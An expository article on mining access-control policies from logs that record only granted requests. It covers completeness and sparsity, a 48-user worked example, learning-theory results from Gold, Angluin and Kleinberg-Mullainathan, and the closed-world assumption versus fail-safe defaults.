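# Learning what is permitted from logs that record only permitted actions

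## What an access log records and what it leaves out

Access control is the branch of computer security that deals with who may do what to which resource, such as whether a nurse may open a given patient's record. An organization's rules for this make up its access-control policy. Many systems also keep an access log, which records users' requests. Researchers have written programs that infer a policy from such a log, a task they call policy mining. People mostly ask for things they are entitled to, so a log contains few or no forbidden actions. It also omits permitted actions that nobody has taken yet. A program that reconstructs a policy from a log therefore has to guess which unrecorded actions are permitted, and it can grant too much or too little.

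### Requests, policies and rules

A user is a person or a program with an account. A resource is anything the organization protects, such as a file or a room, and an operation is something a user might do to it. A request is any combination of the three, whether or not anyone ever tries it, so an organization with 100 users, 50 resources and 2 operations has 10,000 possible requests. Many authors merge the resource and the operation into a single "permission", so that a request is a user paired with a permission.

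A policy allows or denies every possible request, so it is equivalent to the set of requests it allows. The simplest way to write down this set is a table with a row for each user and a column for each permission. Cotrini Jimenez (2019), in *Preventing privilege abuse using policy analysis and policy mining*, explains that such tables become impractical in large organizations because an administrator has to make a decision in every column for each new employee. Grouping permissions into roles, such as "nurse", saves most of that work, but not every organization divides neatly into roles. Cotrini Jimenez gives the example of a university with 10,000 students and 100 courses, where students may see only the courses they take. Two students rarely take exactly the same courses, so in the worst case every student needs a separate role.

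Attribute-based rules avoid this problem. An attribute is a property of a user or a resource, such as a job title or a department. A rule is a list of conditions on attributes, all of which must hold, and a policy is a list of rules, any one of which is enough to grant access. The university needs only one rule: a student may view a course if the course's identifier is among those the student has enrolled in. *Mining Attribute-Based Access Control Policies from Logs* (Xu and Stoller, 2018) gives a richer example from project management, in which users may read a non-proprietary task if they work on its project and have all the expertise it requires. Neither rule names a person, and both apply to students and tasks added later. Administrators like this generality, but it makes mining risky, because a program that infers such a rule from a handful of requests also grants every other request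 that matches.

Policies usually deny requests that match no rule. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati (2026), in *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control*, point out that mining algorithms produce policies that decide every request, either by this default or by some order of precedence among rules. A mined policy therefore never leaves a request undecided, even when the log contained no evidence about it.

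### Four sets of requests

This section distinguishes four sets of requests. The *intended policy* is the set the organization wants allowed, whether or not anyone has written it down. The *implemented policy* is the set the running system actually allows. The *logged requests* are those with an entry in the log, and the *mined policy* is the set that an algorithm's inferred rules allow.

These sets can easily differ. Cotrini Jimenez describes a toy organization with three users and two departments, trading and technology, where users should hold exactly the permissions of their own department. The system mistakenly gives Bob a permission that belongs to the other department and fails to give Charlie one he should have. Neither mistake appears in the log until the affected user makes the request. If Bob does make it, the entry looks like any other successful request. A log's contents depend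 on the implemented policy and on what people happened to do, and the organization's intentions affect them only through those two.

Kumar, Sundaram and Sural (2026), in *Generation of Human Comprehensible Access Control Policies from Audit Logs*, take a more favorable view of logs. They describe how permissions in older systems accumulate over the years, partly through undocumented manual changes, until the written policy is obsolete. They call this policy drift, and they treat the log as the *de facto* policy. That seems right as a description of what people use, but the log omits permissions that nobody has exercised, which are still in effect. A log also cannot by itself show that the organization approves of what it records.

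*Detecting and resolving policy misconfigurations in access-control systems* (Bauer, Garriss and Reiter, 2008) aims directly at the intended policy. Its methods correctly predicted 58% of that policy using data from a deployed system, and they cut by 44% the number of accesses that would have met a burdensome delay at the moment of access. The 58% is measured against the intended policy, which is the harder test because most organizations have no complete list of what they intend.

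### Why anyone mines a log

According to Xu and Stoller, an organization may need to learn its policy from a log because it may be unable to read the policy directly from its working system. The policy may exist only as conditions scattered through a program's code, or no computer may enforce it at all. Logs often exist even then, because many systems produce them for auditing or accounting.

Migration is another reason. According to Kumar and colleagues, an organization that moves from an older system to attribute-based rules often has no formal rules to carry over, and the logs are the only reliable source on existing access. Cotrini Jimenez adds the case of a company that buys a smaller one and has to translate the smaller company's policy into its own policy language. Accumulated exceptions are a further reason. When the system wrongly refuses someone, the administrator tends to add an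 exception for that person, and after enough exceptions nobody can tell what the general rule was supposed to be, though a miner can sometimes recover it.

D'Antoni, Ding and colleagues, most of them at Amazon Web Services, observe in *Automatically Reducing Privilege for Access Control Policies* (2024) that developers write lax policies early on to move fast. Later, the developers may not know exactly which permissions their application needs, or may not fully understand the policy language. In the paper's example, an instructor named Emma sets up cloud storage where teaching assistants will fetch and grade student work. She does not yet know what the folders will be called, so she lets the assistants read and write anything in the class's storage area. She then holds a practice run, collects the log, and uses a program to narrow the policy to what the assistants actually did.

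D'Antoni and colleagues argue that a policy allowing only the logged requests would overfit, matching the record too closely to be useful afterwards. It would fail as soon as a student submitted a file under a name that had not come up in the practice run. A program must therefore allow some requests that nobody has made, even if its whole purpose is to remove permissions.

Recovering a lost policy is a different task from tightening a loose one, although the algorithms can look similar. In recovery, nobody can inspect the policy, so the log is used in its place, and a permission that was never used is missing from the evidence. Emma's policy can be read directly, so an unused permission is a candidate for removal. The two tasks treat the same missing entry in opposite ways, and the log alone is not enough to determine which way is right.

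### What an entry contains

Xu and Stoller define a log entry as a tuple ⟨*u*, *r*, *o*, *t*⟩: user *u* performed operation *o* on resource *r* at time *t*. A log *L* is a sequence of such entries. From it they extract the set

UP(*L*) = { ⟨*u*, *r*, *o*⟩ : ⟨*u*, *r*, *o*, *t*⟩ is in *L* for some time *t* },

which contains every request that occurs at least once, without times or repetitions. (They keep the frequencies separately. Cotrini Jimenez's data did not include frequencies, so there a request made 1,000 times counts the same as a request made once.)

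The tuple has no field for the system's decision and doesn't need one, because in this setting the log contains only requests that were granted. Xu and Stoller conclude that such a positive-only log gives only a lower bound on what users may do. If *M* is the implemented policy and did not change during logging, then UP(*L*) ⊆ *M*, but nothing in *L* limits how much larger *M* might be.

The bound applies to the implemented policy but can fail for the intended one, since a log may contain uses that should never have been allowed. It also depends on people's attributes staying the same, because a promotion or a change of department could alter what someone is permitted to do. Xu and Stoller assume for simplicity that nobody's attributes change during the period of the log.

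Because the log is a lower bound on what is permitted, Xu and Stoller hold that a mined policy should be allowed to include requests that the log does not contain, "but not too many". They call these requests over-assignments. The term is defined relative to the log, so an over-assignment can be a request that the organization wants to permit.

### What is missing, and why

There are three ways for a request to be absent from a positive-only log:

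- The system would allow it, but nobody has made it. This is an unobserved authorization.
- The system would refuse it, and nobody has tried.
- Somebody tried, the system refused, and the log kept no trace.

In the record all of these look identical. A miner wants to add the unobserved authorizations to its policy and leave the rest out.

Not every log throws refusals away, though. Cotrini Jimenez works with logs in which each entry carries the decision, so that the input to a mining algorithm includes one set of allowed requests and another of denied ones. One might hope that the denied set would mark out where permission ends. In practice it is very small. Cotrini Jimenez examined three real logs, two from Amazon and one from the Swiss university ETH Zurich. Each contained less than 10% of all possible requests, and the systems had allowed more than 95% of the requests that were there.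 (The introduction to the thesis puts that share at 90%.)

One Amazon log covers more than 12,000 users and 7,000 resources. Even for the resources Cotrini Jimenez selected as the most requested, fewer than 7% of users had ever requested access. The ETH log covers more than 50,000 users and access to a computer lab. Fewer than 1% of the students had requested access, and the system denied fewer than 5% of those. That is perhaps 25 refusals at most, while tens of thousands of students never asked.

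The refusals that do get into a log are also unrepresentative. Cotrini Jimenez attributes them mostly to human error, such as clicking on the wrong folder, rather than to malice. They are therefore a poor guide to what an intruder would try, and those are the requests that are most important to refuse.

Three logs from two organizations are weak evidence for claims about logs in general. Better evidence is hard to get because real policies and logs are rarely public, as Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati note. Xu and Stoller had no real logs, so they generated theirs from policies they already knew.

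### Completeness and sparsity

Researchers use two easily confused measures of how much a log leaves out. Xu and Stoller use *completeness*, the fraction of permitted requests that appear in the log at least once. Cotrini Jimenez calls a log *sparse* if it contains less than 10% of all possible requests, permitted or not. If a policy permits a share *p* of all possible requests and the log has completeness *c*, the logged grants make up *c* × *p* of all possible requests.

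So a log can be both sparse and complete. If a strict policy permits 2% of all possible requests and users have made every permitted request, the log is 100% complete but contains only 2% of possible requests. A log can also be incomplete without being sparse. Cotrini Jimenez built some artificial logs that contain about half of all possible requests, under policies that permit at least 90% of them. Those logs are far from sparse by the 10% standard, but close to half of the permitted requests are missing.

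Anyone with the log and a list of users and permissions can calculate sparsity, but calculating completeness requires the number of permitted requests, which the miner is trying to find out. Xu and Stoller treat completeness of 90% or higher as typical in practice, but their support for this is indirect. Molloy, Park and Chari, who had earlier mined roles from logs, were satisfied with policies that went at most 0.52% beyond the log, and Xu and Stoller infer that they must have thought the log nearly complete. This is a guess about what Molloy, Park and Chari believed, in a case where nobody knew the actual policy. Completeness of 90% or higher and Cotrini Jimenez's figure of under 10% could both be true of the same log.

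### An example with 48 users

A small example from Cotrini Jimenez's thesis has all of these features. An organization has 48 users and a single permission, so there are 48 possible requests, one per user. Each user has two attributes, a country (France or the United States) and a job (engineer, manager, secretary or technician). There are 16 French users, four in each job, and 32 Americans, eight of them engineers.

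The organization intends to allow all engineers, all secretaries and the French managers. The system actually allows all 16 French users and four of the American engineers. It first refused those four, but the administrator added them as exceptions after they complained. The log shows successful requests from 12 French users, everyone but the technicians, and from the same four American engineers. These head counts follow from proportions in the thesis, which reports logged grants for three quarters of the French users, two thirds of all engineers and half of the American engineers.

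| Set | Who is in it | Users |
|---|---|---|
| Intended policy | All engineers, all secretaries, French managers | 28 |
| Implemented policy | All French users, four American engineers | 20 |
| Logged as allowed | French engineers, managers and secretaries; four American engineers | 16 |
| A mined policy | All engineers; French managers and secretaries | 20 |

The figure of 28 is based on the assumption that the Americans divide evenly among the four jobs, as the count of eight engineers suggests. The last row is the policy that Cotrini Jimenez's own algorithm would produce. It is the same size as the implemented policy but includes the other four American engineers instead of the four French technicians.

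The log's completeness is 80% (16 of 20) measured against the implemented policy and about 57% (16 of 28) measured against the intended policy. The observed grants make up a third of all possible requests, so this log is much denser than the real logs.

The log also contains some refusals, all of them to American managers and technicians. A positive-only log would omit these refusals, so the refused users would look the same as everyone else without a grant. No French technician or American secretary has ever asked for the permission, so neither group has an entry for it, although the organization wants to refuse the French technicians and allow the American secretaries.

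## Why permitted examples alone cannot fix the boundary

In the 48-user example, a positive-only log shows 16 users receiving the permission and has no entry for the other 32. Each of those 32 might or might not be entitled to it, so 2^32 policies (about 4.3 billion) are consistent with the log. They range from allowing only the 16 recorded users to allowing all 48. The intended policy, which allows 28 users, is one of them, but nothing in the log distinguishes it from the others.

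Logging for longer rules out only policies that deny permission to someone who received it. Each user who newly receives the permission halves the number of policies that fit the log. The policy that allows everyone always fits, because no grant contradicts it.

### How the rule language decides

A miner chooses only among the policies its rule language can express, which may be very few of the 4.3 billion sets. Suppose a policy must be a single rule that requires at most one value for each attribute. The rule can require France, require the United States or ignore country, and it can require one of four jobs or ignore job, which makes 3 × 5 = 15 possible rules. The log contains both French and American users, so the rule must ignore country. It also contains engineers, managers and secretaries, so the rule must ignore job too, which leaves only the rule that allows all 48 users.

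If a condition may list several values, then "engineer, manager or secretary" also fits the log, and it allows 36 users. If a policy may contain any number of rules, it can allow any combination of the eight groups defined by country and job. To fit the log, it must include the four groups that have grants and may include any of the other four, so 2^4 = 16 policies fit. The smallest allows 20 users and is the same policy that Cotrini Jimenez's algorithm produces. It can't be smaller, because no rule about country and job can separate the four American engineers who have grants from the four who don't. The smallest policy shrinks to the log itself only if rules may also name individuals.

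| What a policy may contain | Policies that fit the log | Users in the smallest | Users in the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rule, one value per attribute | 1 | 48 | 48 |
| One rule, several values per attribute | 2 | 36 | 48 |
| Any number of rules on country and job | 16 | 20 | 48 |
| Any number of rules, which may name users | 2^32 | 16 | 48 |

The log is identical in all four rows. A miner that takes the smallest fitting policy could return anywhere from 16 to 48 users, depending on a choice somebody made before looking at the data.

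Policy miners often look for the simplest policy rather than the one that grants the least access, which is dangerous when the log contains no refusals. *Mining Domain-Based Policies* (Zhang and Fong, 2023) studies networks of devices that send each other messages, and groups devices with the same access into protection domains. It treats a missing log entry as "don't care", so the algorithm may fill it in as either a grant or a denial. Citing Occam's razor, the paper chooses the filling that needs the fewest domains, and it proves that finding this filling is NP-complete, meaning that no known algorithm is fast on every case. The paper's logs may contain denials, and the method depends on them. If a log contains only grants, a single domain in which every device may do everything always fits it, and this is the simplest policy possible.

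### Gold's theorem

In 1967, E. Mark Gold studied essentially whether this ambiguity would fade if the log ran forever, partly with children's language learning in mind. *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data* (Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007) surveys his model, in which a language is a set of strings. The same mathematics applies if the strings are requests and the language is a policy.

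A *text* for a language *L* is an infinite sequence that contains every member of *L* and nothing else, in any order, with repetitions allowed. After each item, the learner outputs a hypothesis. It identifies *L* in the limit if, from some point on, it keeps outputting the same correct hypothesis. It doesn't have to detect when it has reached that point. A class of languages is identifiable if one learner succeeds on every text for every language in the class.

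Gold proved that no learner can identify a class that contains all finite languages and at least one infinite language. Suppose a learner succeeds on every finite language, and let *L* = {*w*₁, *w*₂, *w*₃, …} be infinite. We show the learner *w*₁ over and over. Continued forever, this would be a text for {*w*₁}, so the learner must eventually guess {*w*₁}. When it does, we switch to showing it *w*₂ over and over. Continued forever, the sequence would now be a text for {*w*₁, *w*₂}, so the learner must eventually guess that set. We then move on to *w*₃, and so on. Every member of *L* appears in the resulting sequence, so it is a text for *L*, but the learner changes its guess infinitely often and never settles on *L*.

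In access control, the finite languages could be lists of named people and the infinite one could be "anyone who ever works here". A miner that gets every list right never infers that access is open to all. If a miner does infer this after seeing 500 names, but the policy was a list containing those 500 people, no later grant will correct the error.

If the log also recorded refusals, a learner could rule out any wrong hypothesis. A learner that sees every string labeled as inside or outside the language can work down a list of candidates and keep the first one that fits all the labels so far. Any wrong candidate misclassifies some string, and the learner eventually sees that string with its correct label. Lange and colleagues point out that a learner that sees only grants cannot detect when its hypothesis is too large.

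### Angluin's tell-tale condition

Gold's theorem rules out classes with too many small sets in them, but it leaves others open. In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out which classes are identifiable. Her condition is that every language *L*ⱼ in the class has a *tell-tale*, a finite set *T*ⱼ ⊆ *L*ⱼ such that

if *T*ⱼ ⊆ *L*ₖ ⊆ *L*ⱼ for some *L*ₖ in the class, then *L*ₖ = *L*ⱼ.

In other words, once the learner has seen all of *T*ⱼ, no smaller candidate inside *L*ⱼ can account for the data. The learner goes through its list of candidates and guesses the first one that contains everything seen so far and whose tell-tale has already appeared. If it settles on *L*ⱼ while the true language is *L*, then *T*ⱼ ⊆ *L* ⊆ *L*ⱼ, and the condition forces *L* = *L*ⱼ. (The method also requires a procedure that lists the members of each tell-tale, though the procedure need not announce when it has finished.)

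In the one-rule language of the 48-user example, a French engineer and an American manager form a tell-tale for "everyone", because no narrower rule covers both. If the language can express any list of names and the organization never stops hiring, "everyone" has no tell-tale, because any finite set of users is itself a narrower policy that covers them.

Angluin also found a simpler condition, finite thickness, that is sufficient though not necessary. A class has finite thickness if each string belongs to only finitely many of its languages. Single rules over a fixed set of attributes satisfy this condition. With two attributes, a French engineer matches exactly four rules (everyone, all French users, all engineers, French engineers), and with *m* attributes any user matches 2^*m*. Lange and colleagues report that if a class has finite thickness, the unions of up to *k* of its languages are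 also identifiable for any fixed *k*, which covers policies with up to *k* such rules. The guarantee fails without a cap on the number of rules. Their counterexample is a class that contains the set of all strings and every single-string set. Its finite unions include every finite set, so Gold's theorem applies. A policy language that offers both "everyone" and "this one user", with unlimited rules, has the same structure.

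A cautious designer might want a learner that never guesses too broadly, even before it reaches the right answer. One way to get this is to have the learner change its guess only when an example contradicts it. Steffen Lange and Thomas Zeugmann showed that some identifiable classes have no successful learner of this kind. Their construction relies on the halting problem (whether a given program ever stops) and doesn't resemble any policy an administrator would write. Such learners exist for policies of at most *k* rules over fixed attributes, so the obstacle there is knowing *k*.

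### Tolerating some error

Identifying the exact policy is a lot to ask, so an organization might settle for one that is nearly right. Natarajan in 1987 and Shvaytser in 1990 worked out when a learner can achieve this from positive examples, and Kivinen (1995), in *Learning Reliably and with One-Sided Error*, gave sharp bounds on the number of examples. Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues (2026), in *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?*, restate the result in modern terms. The examples are drawn independently from an unknown distribution over permitted requests. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner must output a policy that allows nothing forbidden and fails to allow at most a share ε of requests from the same distribution.

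The *VC dimension* of a class of policies measures how flexible the class is. It is the size of the largest set of requests on which the class can produce every possible pattern of allowing and denying. The *intersection closure* of a class adds every policy that results from intersecting finitely many of its members. A class is learnable from permitted examples alone if and only if the VC dimension of its intersection closure is at most polynomial in the number of yes/no attributes that describe a request.

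A learner that must never allow a forbidden request can allow at most the intersection of all the policies that fit the grants it has seen. The true policy is one of these, so the intersection lies inside it and allows nothing forbidden. Anything larger would include a request that some fitting policy forbids, and that policy might be the true one.

If the class of policies is closed under intersection, the requests permitted by every policy that fits the log form the smallest policy in the class that fits. Single rules such as "French and engineer" have this property, because the intersection of two such rules is the rule that combines their conditions. If the conditions conflict, the intersection is empty. With two or more attributes, the VC dimension of this class is at most the number of attributes. Auer and Ortner prove that on an intersection-closed class of VC dimension *d*, taking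 the smallest fitting hypothesis needs on the order of (1/ε)(*d* log *d* + log(1/δ)) examples. The smallest policy works here because it never permits a request that the true policy forbids, and because the class's limited VC dimension makes it unlikely to keep missing common requests after that many examples.

Hanneke and colleagues describe a class of policies that contains "everyone" and, for each person, "everyone except that person". An organization with at most one suspended account would have a policy like this. The VC dimension is only 1, since no policy in the class denies two people at once. Yet anyone missing from the log might be the suspended user, so the intersection of all policies that fit the log contains only the people already in it. A miner that must never admit the suspended user therefore can't admit anyone new, however long the log is.

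Numerical rules can fail in the same way. Suppose access depends on a weighted sum of two scores, so that the permitted users lie on one side of a straight line. Intersections of such regions include all convex polygons. However many users lie on a circle, a convex polygon can contain any subset of them and exclude the rest, so the VC dimension of the intersection closure is infinite. *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis, 2025) describes the classical picture as largely negative for this reason, and avoids the problem by giving the learner a second sample from a reference distribution. A log of grants does not contain that information.

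Policies with unlimited rules over a fixed set of attributes are also closed under intersection, but they are too flexible. The 48-user example has eight groups, and a policy can allow any selection of them, so the VC dimension is 8. With 20 yes/no attributes, there are more than a million groups. The smallest policy that fits the log admits a group only after one of its members has appeared there, so log entries for one group don't help decide whether to admit another.

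These results depend on the true policy being in the class. In the 48-user example, no single rule expresses the intended policy, so the guarantee against allowing forbidden requests does not apply. The smallest single rule that fits the log allows everyone, including 20 users whom the organization wants to refuse. If the rule language can express too little, the result is over-assignment relative to the intended policy, and if it can express too much, the miner only reproduces the log. The log gives little help in choosing between such languages, since a rule that allows everyone fits any set of grants.

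One remedy is to let the miner abstain, but this can require a very large number of examples. Kivinen (1992), in *Problems in Computational Learning Theory*, analyzed a model by Ronald Rivest and Robert Sloan in which a learner may answer "don't know" but must never give a wrong "yes" or "no". For simple conjunctions of yes/no attributes, the number of examples needed in this model grows faster than any polynomial in the number of attributes. For rectangles, which correspond to rules that set a range on each of two numerical attributes, no finite sample is enough.

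### How far the theorems apply to access logs

Gold's theorem doesn't apply to an organization at any given moment, because the theorem requires an infinite language and the organization has finitely many users and files. With 48 users and one permission, there are 2^48 possible policies, and every finite collection of candidates is identifiable in the limit. The learner can guess that the permitted users are exactly those in the log. If every permitted user eventually requests access, this guess becomes correct when the last of them does.

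A learner that allows only requests already granted in the log refuses each permitted request until somebody has made it successfully, and it can't tell when the last permitted user has asked. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) shows that even with two candidate sets, no fixed number of examples guarantees that a learner has identified the right one. If the candidates are all strings and all strings of even length, both remain possible however many even-length strings the learner has seen. Similarly, a log with 10,000 grants to French staff and none to anyone else fits both "all staff" and "French staff".

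The organization also keeps changing as people join and create files. A policy that must cover an open-ended number of future users is better modeled as an infinite set, so Gold's argument becomes relevant again, although no real log is infinite.

The theorems' other assumption, that a text eventually includes every member of the language, fits access logs even worse, because people need not use every permission they have. The French technicians in the example have never used theirs. If two policies differ only in requests nobody ever makes, they produce the same log, and no learner can tell them apart. Yet a class of just two policies satisfies Angluin's condition, so the classical theorems overstate what can be learned from logs.

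The bounded-error results don't require every permitted request to appear in the log, but they weight errors by how often each request occurs. Failing to learn a permission that accounts for one request in 100,000 hardly affects the miss rate, even if someone needs that permission in an emergency. The bounds also assume that log entries are independent, but an employee who opened a file yesterday is likely to open it again today. A million log entries may therefore contain far less information than a million independent draws would.

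### Producing valid members without identifying the set

Kleinberg and Mullainathan studied a task in which the learner has to generate new members of a language rather than identify the language. An opponent picks an infinite language *K* from a countable list of candidates and reveals its members one at a time. At each step the learner outputs one string it has not seen. It succeeds if, from some step on, all its outputs belong to *K*. They call this generation in the limit and prove that a single algorithm achieves it for every countable list of infinite languages, including lists on which identification is impossible. They had language models in mind, but the theorem applies to sets in general.

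Arithmetic progressions show the gap between identifying a set and producing new members of it. Let the candidates be all progressions of whole numbers, some starting at a fixed number and others running forever in both directions. An opponent can keep extending the revealed numbers downward, which prevents the learner from settling whether the set has a starting point and therefore from identifying it. But once the learner has seen 10 and 13, it knows that 16, 19, 22 and so on belong to the set, whatever else the set contains.

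At step *t*, the general algorithm looks at the first *t* candidates and discards those that don't contain everything revealed so far. A remaining candidate is *critical* if it is a subset of every remaining candidate before it in the list. The algorithm then outputs an unseen string from the last critical candidate.

This works because the true language *K* is somewhere in the list, with only finitely many candidates before it. Any earlier candidate that does not contain all of *K* is ruled out when a string it lacks appears. After finitely many steps, the only earlier candidates left are supersets of *K*, so *K* is critical and remains so. Any critical candidate further down the list is a subset of *K*, so the algorithm's output is valid whichever one it uses, even though it never identifies which candidate is *K*.

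When the list of candidates is finite, the learner can even know in advance how many examples it needs. A finite list has finitely many intersections, and some of these may be finite sets. Once the learner has seen more distinct strings than the largest finite intersection contains, the intersection of all candidates that still fit must be infinite, and every string in it is safe. For example, if the candidates are "all staff" and "French staff", a miner can approve the next French hire immediately, although it may never learn whether Americans are allowed.

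### What the guarantee costs in coverage

The algorithm stays safe by restricting itself to smaller and smaller subsets, so it can end up producing a vanishing fraction of *K*. *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2025) measures the share of the first *N* members of *K*, listed in a fixed order, that an algorithm ever outputs. It gives a better algorithm, which guarantees a share of at least one half in the limit as *N* grows. No algorithm can guarantee more, because the opponent can reveal about half the strings before the algorithm outputs them.

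Their paper also drops the assumption, which access logs violate, that the opponent eventually reveals all of *K*. The opponent may reveal only an infinite subset *C*. Generation is still possible for every countable list of candidates, and if *C* makes up a share α of *K*, the algorithm can cover at least α/2 of *K*. However, the learner needs a different method. Suppose each candidate *L*ₙ contains every natural number except *n*, the number missing from *K* is odd, and the opponent reveals only even numbers. The learner can never be certain that any single candidate lies inside *K*, but it can intersect the first *t* candidates that still fit the examples. This intersection excludes every unseen number up to some point, and once that point passes the missing number, the whole intersection lies inside *K*.

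This is the same suspended-account class for which a safe learner could not admit anybody new. The results don't conflict, because the guarantees differ. Generation in the limit allows any finite number of invalid outputs at the start. An organization that acted on those outputs might admit the suspended user, and it could never tell whether the invalid outputs had stopped.

In *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination* (Mehrotra, Velegkas and colleagues, 2025), the opponent can both withhold members of *K* and insert wrong entries, which are strings from outside *K*. Generation remains possible for every countable list if and only if the fraction of wrong entries tends to zero. A system that keeps granting one mistaken request in a thousand falls outside that guarantee. Covering a fixed share of *K* is harder, because it becomes impossible for some lists if wrong entries never stop,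 even if their rate keeps falling.

Recent papers suggest that high average coverage can hide serious gaps. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) finds that a valid generator can have essentially perfect coverage along a fixed ordering of the set and still, in the worst case, be forced to leave local stretches of it nearly empty. In a mined policy, such a stretch could be one department whose staff the system always refuses. *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (2026) proves strong impossibility results for generators that must be valid and also cover the set promptly, but shows that allowing occasional errors makes broad coverage possible. However, *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) gives lists of candidates on which a higher error rate does not improve coverage.

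### Staying inside a boundary and drawing it

A generator can avoid every doubtful case because it chooses its own outputs. This is enough for some access-control jobs, such as suggesting a few extra permissions for a new employee. The program can suggest only permissions that every plausible policy would allow, and omitting the rest does no harm.

A program that enforces a policy cannot choose which requests it handles, because users choose them. When an American secretary asks for the permission for the first time, the program has to allow or refuse the request, and a program that answers every such request correctly has in effect identified the policy. One could turn a generator into an enforcement program by refusing every request outside the set the generator treats as safe. Even once that set was valid, the program would turn away permitted users, and the theorems on coverage do not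 limit how many of them come from the same group.

Kleinberg and Wei also study a goal between the two, which is closer to what an organization wants from a miner. The learner must eventually name a set *M* with *C* ⊆ *M* ⊆ *K*, where *C* is everything the opponent ever reveals. As a policy, *M* would allow every permitted request that people actually make and no request that the organization forbids. It could err only by denying permitted requests that nobody makes. They characterize the lists of candidates for which a learner can reach this goal. Some lists don't qualify because the opponent may reveal all of *K*, in which case *M* must equal *K* and the goal becomes Gold's identification problem.

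## Reading a missing entry as a denial

The simplest way to resolve the ambiguity is to assume that the log is complete. Every request without an entry then counts as forbidden, and exactly one policy fits the log. In the 48-user example, this policy gives the permission to the 16 recorded users and denies it to the other 32. But the organization wants to allow 12 of those 32, namely four American engineers and eight American secretaries.

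### Closed and open worlds

Database researchers have worked with this assumption since the 1970s. Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, called it the closed-world assumption, under which the reader may treat a simple positive statement as false if the database gives no way to prove it. In Reiter's example, someone who finds no entry in an airline database for Air Canada flight 103 between Vancouver and Toulouse will conclude that the flight does not connect the two cities. Under the open-world assumption, the missing entry leaves it unknown whether the flight connects them.

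Reiter also gives a table of four teachers (a, b, c and d) and three students (A, B and C). Teacher a teaches A and B, b teaches B, and c teaches C. If we ask who does not teach B, the closed-world answer is c and d. The open-world answer is nobody, because the table contains no negative facts. To answer such questions without the closed-world assumption, someone would have to enter the eight false pairs alongside the four true ones. Negative facts usually far outnumber positive ones, so Reiter thought it might not be feasible to record them all.

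For a positive-only log *L*, let *Q* be the set of all possible requests. The closed-world assumption then gives

denied requests = *Q* \ UP(*L*),

which is everything in *Q* that never appears in the log.

Reiter's full definition also covers databases with if-then rules, where the assumption applies only to what the rules cannot prove. Suppose an organization knows that anyone who may edit a file may also read it. A logged edit then proves that the user may read the file, even if the log has no entry for reading. Applying such rules before treating missing entries as denials produces fewer false denials.

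With other kinds of background knowledge, the closed-world assumption can lead to a contradiction. Suppose the organization knows that Alice or Bob may approve the payroll but not which of them, and the log has no approval by either. Neither permission can be proved, so the assumption implies that neither may approve it, which contradicts what the organization knows. Reiter proved that this never happens in a consistent database made up of plain facts and if-then rules that each have a single conclusion. A log is a list of plain facts, so applying the assumption to it never produces a contradiction, though the denials may still be false.

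Reiter warned that the closed-world assumption "presumes total knowledge about the domain being represented" but thought most applications met that condition. An airline meets it because it decides which flights exist and enters them itself. An access log, however, accumulates entries as people do their work, and nobody checks whether those entries form a full list of what is allowed.

### Refusing a request without judging it

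Many secure systems refuse any request that their rules do not list. This practice resembles the closed-world assumption but has a different justification. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles for protection mechanisms. One of them, fail-safe defaults, is to base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion, so that a system refuses a request unless there is a reason to allow it.

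They favor treating a missing entry as a denial because it makes mistakes easier to notice. When a designer forgets to list a permission, the system refuses somebody who needs it, and people soon notice the error. A forgotten prohibition makes the system allow too much, and normal use may never expose the error because users seldom attempt improper access.

Fail-safe defaults are a rule for acting on incomplete information. When an American secretary first asks for the permission, the system can refuse her because it has no record of whether she is entitled to it. An administrator who reviews the refusal still has to decide whether she is entitled. Under the closed-world assumption, the administrator would already have concluded that she is not, so he would have no reason to review the refusal and might even treat her request as an attempted intrusion.

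A mining program that merely refuses unlisted requests can still propose a rule that covers all secretaries and ask somebody to confirm it. If it instead records the 32 missing users as denials, the American secretaries become eight pieces of evidence against that rule.

Refusing unlisted requests works well with an access control list, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as a list of those authorized to have access to some object. Someone wrote the list to grant access, so anyone not on it has no access under the implemented policy. But a log records only the permissions people have used, so a person may hold a permission that never appears in it.

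### The steps from a missing entry to a denial

The inference from a log to a denial has three premises, which can be labeled by what they concern:

- *Use.* People make every permitted request at least once during the logging period.
- *Recording.* Whenever someone makes a permitted request, the log keeps an entry for it.
- *Correctness.* The organization wants to allow every request in the log.

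Let *I* be the intended policy and *R* the set of requests that people make. The premises are then use (*I* ⊆ *R*), recording (*I* ∩ *R* ⊆ UP(*L*)) and correctness (UP(*L*) ⊆ *I*). Use and recording together give *I* ⊆ UP(*L*), so a request that is not in the log is not permitted. Correctness gives the converse, that every request in the log is permitted. With all three premises, the log and the intended policy are the same set.

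Assuming that every permitted request was made and recorded amounts to assuming that the log is 100% complete. Even slightly lower completeness causes problems. Suppose the organization with 10,000 possible requests permits 500 of them and the log contains 450. Completeness is then 90%, the level that Xu and Stoller treat as typical. The closed-world assumption labels the other 9,550 requests as forbidden and is wrong about 50 of them. That is an error rate of only about 0.5%, but those 50 requests are a tenth of everything the organization permits.

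Each of the following invented cases describes an ordinary situation in which a premise fails. The use premise is the most likely to fail, and it can do so for several unrelated reasons.

A hospital might have an emergency account that lets the doctor on duty open any patient's record when the normal login service is down. Doctors need it about once in ten years. A one-year log will probably contain no entry for it, and an administrator who reads the missing entry as a denial will remove the account. Nobody will notice until the login service next fails and a doctor urgently needs a record. Ten years of logging might capture one use, but by then most of the staff and many of the systems will have changed.

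An accountant closes the company's books every December 31. A log that runs from January to November contains thousands of her entries but none for closing the books. More entries from those months would not help, because the log has to cover December 31. This gap is easier to fix than the one for the emergency account, since the company knows the date in advance.

Suppose a new employee joins in the last week of logging and uses two of her 40 permissions. She has had no time to use the other 38, so the log has no entries for them. The closed-world assumption treats each missing entry as a denial, even if colleagues with the same job have used all 40 permissions. To extend their permissions to her, a miner has to drop this assumption.

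Another employee is allowed to book the company's video studio, but nobody has told him. When he needs it, he asks a colleague to book it, so the log records the colleague's request. He could work there for 20 years without producing an entry of his own. A longer log would not reveal his permission unless someone told him about it.

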